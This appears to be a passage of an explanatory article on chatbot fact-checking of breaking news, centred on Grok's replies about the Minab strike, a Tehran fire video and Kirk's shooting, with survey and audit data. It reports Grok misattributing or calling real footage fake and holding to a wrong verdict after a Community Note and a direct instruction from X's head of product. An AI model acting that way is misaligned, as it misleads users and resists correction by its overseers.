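On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff. Factnameh found that Grok told users that footage of the aftermath came from a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. In another reply, Grok said it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. People on X were already claiming that it was old footage from Pakistan or Afghanistan, so Grok may have taken the idea from their posts.

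In other replies about Minab, Grok repeatedly cited the professional fact-checkers at Factnameh, who had begun verifying the footage within hours and traced key clips to the school. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted 560 mentions of the outlet in Grok's replies, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. There were three mentions on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 214 on the next.

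These numbers suggest that Grok can find and use a fact-check quickly. ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so we can't tell how often Grok does this, and it did not measure the replies' accuracy. The total is also tiny compared with Grok's overall traffic. Still, in both the Minab and airport replies, Grok did better when someone had already checked the particular footage and published the result in words. The same thing happened in the week of Kirk's death, when Grok changed its answer about the Trump video after Farid published his analysis.

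In March 2026, however, such text did not correct Grok. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed flames in the drainage channels along a city boulevard. Grok said the video showed the 2017 Skirball Fire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users added notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the California fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note".

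Grok said it had checked again, including footage from the BBC, Al Jazeera and the Associated Press, and that the clip still matched the California fire. RTÉ reported that it dismissed the Persian signs in the picture as edited and concluded, "Real events yes, this video no."

Grok accepted that the strikes had happened but did not connect them to the video. News reports can establish that an event took place, but someone still has to match a particular clip to it, and Grok relied on its own weak reading of the pictures to do that. It ignored the Community Note, which addressed the clip directly. We can't tell from the exchange whether that was because of Grok's earlier answer in the thread, its supposed visual match or something else.

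The Kirk replies may involve both kinds of failure. On Wednesday afternoon Grok could find little or no verified text about the video, so its guesses are relatively easy to understand. By Thursday there was plenty of text confirming the death. When Grok accepted the death but still mentioned a "meme video", it made the Tehran mistake of separating a real event from its footage. That mistake doesn't explain the replies that denied the death altogether, for which a failed or skipped search seems more likely.

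X hides Community Notes written to confirm that a post is accurate, so no note could have shown readers that the Kirk video was real, the way one had shown them that the airport was fake. Volunteers still write such notes, and Wack and Warren found 2,981 of them on the posts in their early-2026 data.

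## How accurate are chatbot fact-checks, and does that hold for breaking news?

Over months of ordinary use, Grok's verdicts come close to those of professional fact-checkers. The best evidence is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which counted more than 1.5 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. The researchers had professionals rate a sample of the posts users had asked about, then compared those ratings with the bots' answers.

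Wack and Warren's results changed as their sample grew. In the first public version of their paper, from February 2026, Grok's ratings of 100 posts matched those of the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The September version covers 188 posts, each rated by three hired fact-checkers. In it, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

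This doesn't mean Grok was wrong 42% of the time, because the professionals often disagreed with each other and no bot could have matched all of them. Many disagreements were also probably mild. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they had both checked, but one rated the post "true" and the other "false" in only 13.6% of cases.

Developer versions of Grok, which programmers query directly, did better than the bot on X. They agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Some of the bot's mistakes may therefore come from how xAI set it up on X, though the developer versions may have included newer models.

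Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. When the researchers revealed which model had written the answer, reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people believe a chatbot's mistakes when it fact-checks political headlines. The chatbot identified most of the false headlines, but when it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people became less likely to believe that headline.

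### Doubting what is true

Wack and Warren use the term "incorrect rejection" for doubting or dismissing something true. Anyone who watched the real video of Kirk's shooting and decided it was fake made this mistake, and Grok's false claims encouraged it.

To find out how often people doubt true claims, Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 with phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899 queries. After excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Of the posts that Grok judged true or false, it judged 51.4% true, so people seem to question accurate posts about as often as false ones.

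That figure depends on Grok's judgement. Wack and Warren also gave 600 of the queries to Perplexity. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is reassuring, but two chatbots can make the same mistake, as Grok and Perplexity did about Kirk's death.

Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed Community Note, and none of those notes confirmed that a post was true, because X doesn't display notes that do. In March 2022, X stopped giving confirming notes any status, such as "Helpful", explaining that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed giving them statuses, but without making them eligible for display.

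Wack and Warren's data cast doubt on the reason X gave. In 2022, raters ticked "doesn't need a note" in 11.2% of negative ratings of confirming notes, but in 49.4% of negative ratings of notes that called a post misleading. In the 2026 sample, 60.6% of ratings of confirming notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

A volunteer who could prove that the Kirk footage was real had to find a post that denied it, perhaps one of Grok's own, and flag that post as misleading. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm that a claim is true either, as only 8% of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true".

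Even a modest error rate would produce many wrong replies at this scale. If 47,899 queries are a 10% sample from 59 days, users sent about 8,100 such queries a day. If Grok answered all of them and got 10% wrong, it would post about 810 wrong public replies a day. The 10% error rate is an assumption, and Grok may not have answered every query. But the sample included only queries with a few English phrases, so the real number of requests was higher.

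### Why the tests disagree

NewsGuard regularly tests how leading chatbots respond to false claims in the news, usually ten at a time. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard words each prompt as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The table shows four of its audits.

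| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) came out six days before the shooting. The headline is correct, but the chatbots also debunked more claims than a year earlier, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share they got wrong rose from about 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

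The rate had dropped to just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). In August, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026) reported that ten Western chatbots had failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. That test covered a single subject and counted refusals as failures, so it doesn't directly continue the series.

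The results also depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard picks. Between June and July 2025, the combined share of false answers and non-answers fell from 40% to 25%. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so July's claims were probably easier. The test uses only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot gets wrong adds ten percentage points to the failure rate.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, attributed June's poor result to a run of breaking news, when reliable information was often scarce or late. But the claim chatbots repeated most, that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, had also appeared in the Telegraph and on News.com.au. Six of the 11 chatbots confirmed it six days after it first appeared online, and so did Grok and Perplexity on X. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and emailed the tracking company,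 which a chatbot can't do if it only searches existing text.

NPR got a more favourable result when it worked with NewsGuard in July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. Six chatbots, including Grok, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR called this surprisingly good, although the failure rate of about a quarter is close to NewsGuard's January figure, which sounded alarming.

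NPR's best evidence for the chatbots is that they left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did. AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found much more cause for concern. From February, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before the article appeared. Of those 33, 27 concerned a picture or video, and Grok was wrong in 23. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

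In one case, Grok said an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances showed an arson attack on a Jewish charity in London. The attack had happened, but the picture did not show it. NPR's questions, such as who had shelled a Ukrainian monastery, could often be settled with a written source. Full Fact mostly asked what a particular image showed, before its own answer was available.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from what most people use. Google said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a new test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were probably already online. In Full Fact's second round of tests, chatbots often corrected themselves by citing those articles.

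NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact all build their tests around false claims. A chatbot that called everything false would do very well on them, even though it would be useless to someone asking about a real video. So these tests can't measure how often chatbots call something true false, as Grok did with Kirk's shooting. Full Fact recorded one example, in which a Gemini model said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated and repeated this after the fact-check was published.

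### Does the average apply in the first hours?

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that chatbots can handle new information. Over two weeks in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their colleagues asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day about details in that day's BBC reports. Grok 4 got 95.0% right. The full paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), compares this with an earlier test on current news, in which the best systems scored about 60% in 2022.

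But the BBC had already published an article containing the answer to each question. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Over 70% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or from relying on an article about something slightly different. In the first minutes after a shooting, there may not be a correct article yet.

Accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers put a false detail into the questions, Grok's accuracy fell to 70.0% and GPT-5's to 19.0%. People often repeat rumours in their questions while news is breaking, as those who asked Grok about Michael Mallinson did. Accuracy also fell by 16–17% when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

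Grok could also do badly on images and videos without lowering its overall score much. In Wack and Warren's sample, about 90% of the answered queries were about whether a stated claim was true, and only 5% were about whether an image, video or recording was authentic.

The evidence suggests that Grok is less accurate in the first hours of an event than it is on average, especially about footage. Nobody knows by how much, because none of these studies compared its answers hour by hour. Journalists also tend to report failures, and Grok handled at least one wartime rumour cautiously, about the Iranian general Esmail Qaani. Mantzarlis, who warned against using Grok for breaking news, also thinks its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale".

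An average also doesn't show when the errors happen. In the example above, the 810 wrong replies would probably not be spread evenly. If Grok misread one viral video, it could mislead hundreds of people within an hour while its accuracy for the month barely changed. Suzgun, Zou and their colleagues add that people are more likely to rely on a system that is wrong 5% of the time than on one wrong 30% of the time, so they may be less prepared for its errors.

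### The case for asking Grok anyway

Without Grok, many people would get no answer. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically replied in 59 seconds, while displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note.

Asking a chatbot to correct someone may also be less unpleasant than doing it yourself. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. The topics included false claims that mass shootings had been staged. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

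Grok may not have caused this striking difference. People chose whether to involve Grok, and the Grok group included users who had only asked it whether a claim was true. Asking a question is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. The study also didn't measure whether Grok's corrections were accurate or changed anyone's mind.

A fast answer is useful only if it is correct. On the afternoon of the shooting, Grok posted unverified answers immediately. Community Notes had an advantage because it could show nothing while volunteers worked out what had happened.

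Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, whose volunteers sometimes correct it. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared participation after Grok's introduction with the earlier trend and found that note requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all declined over three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a fall in proposed notes, but say they can't show that Grok caused it.

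### What would help?

When no reliable information is available, a chatbot should say so, as Grok should have done about Kirk's condition. But it should not refuse every question about the news. In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time and debunked only about half of the false claims. Lin and Blachez found that Chinese chatbots failed on pro-China claims 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects sensitive in Beijing.

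Tests should reward caution when it is justified. NewsGuard counts non-answers as failures in its broader failure rate, which makes sense when good evidence exists but not in the first minutes of an event. A chatbot also has to put any warning that a claim is unconfirmed at the start of its answer. In NPR's test, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a report from a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

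Links to sources would let people check an answer, but most of the Grok replies that Wack and Warren studied neither named a source nor linked to one. Names alone aren't enough, since Grok's false answer about Mallinson named three large newsrooms and would have counted as sourced. Even when an answer includes real links, the linked pages may not support it. NPR cites research that found this problem with about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

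Grok could also show when each source was published and when it last searched. A user asking about Kirk could then have seen that the newest article predated the shooting. None of these studies tested this. Giving chatbots better evidence does have some support. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked.

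X is already trying another approach, in which AI programs draft Community Notes and people rate them. Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact checking on social media* quotes the summary of a three-month field test on X, in which the researchers' program examined text, images and video, searched X and the web, and submitted notes through X's official feature for AI writers. According to Indicator, AI writers produced 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January.

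Unlike Grok's replies, these notes need approval from people before readers see them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the same rule applies whether a person or a program wrote the note. This should stop some confidently stated mistakes, but a note that an AI drafts within minutes could still wait hours for enough ratings.

Under X's current rules, an AI-written note confirming that the Kirk video was real would have stayed hidden too. Wack and Warren suggest that X test showing confirming notes that meet the same standards of evidence and agreement as other notes. They would also want to know whether readers might read too much into a confirmation, for example by trusting a misleading caption on a video confirmed as genuine.
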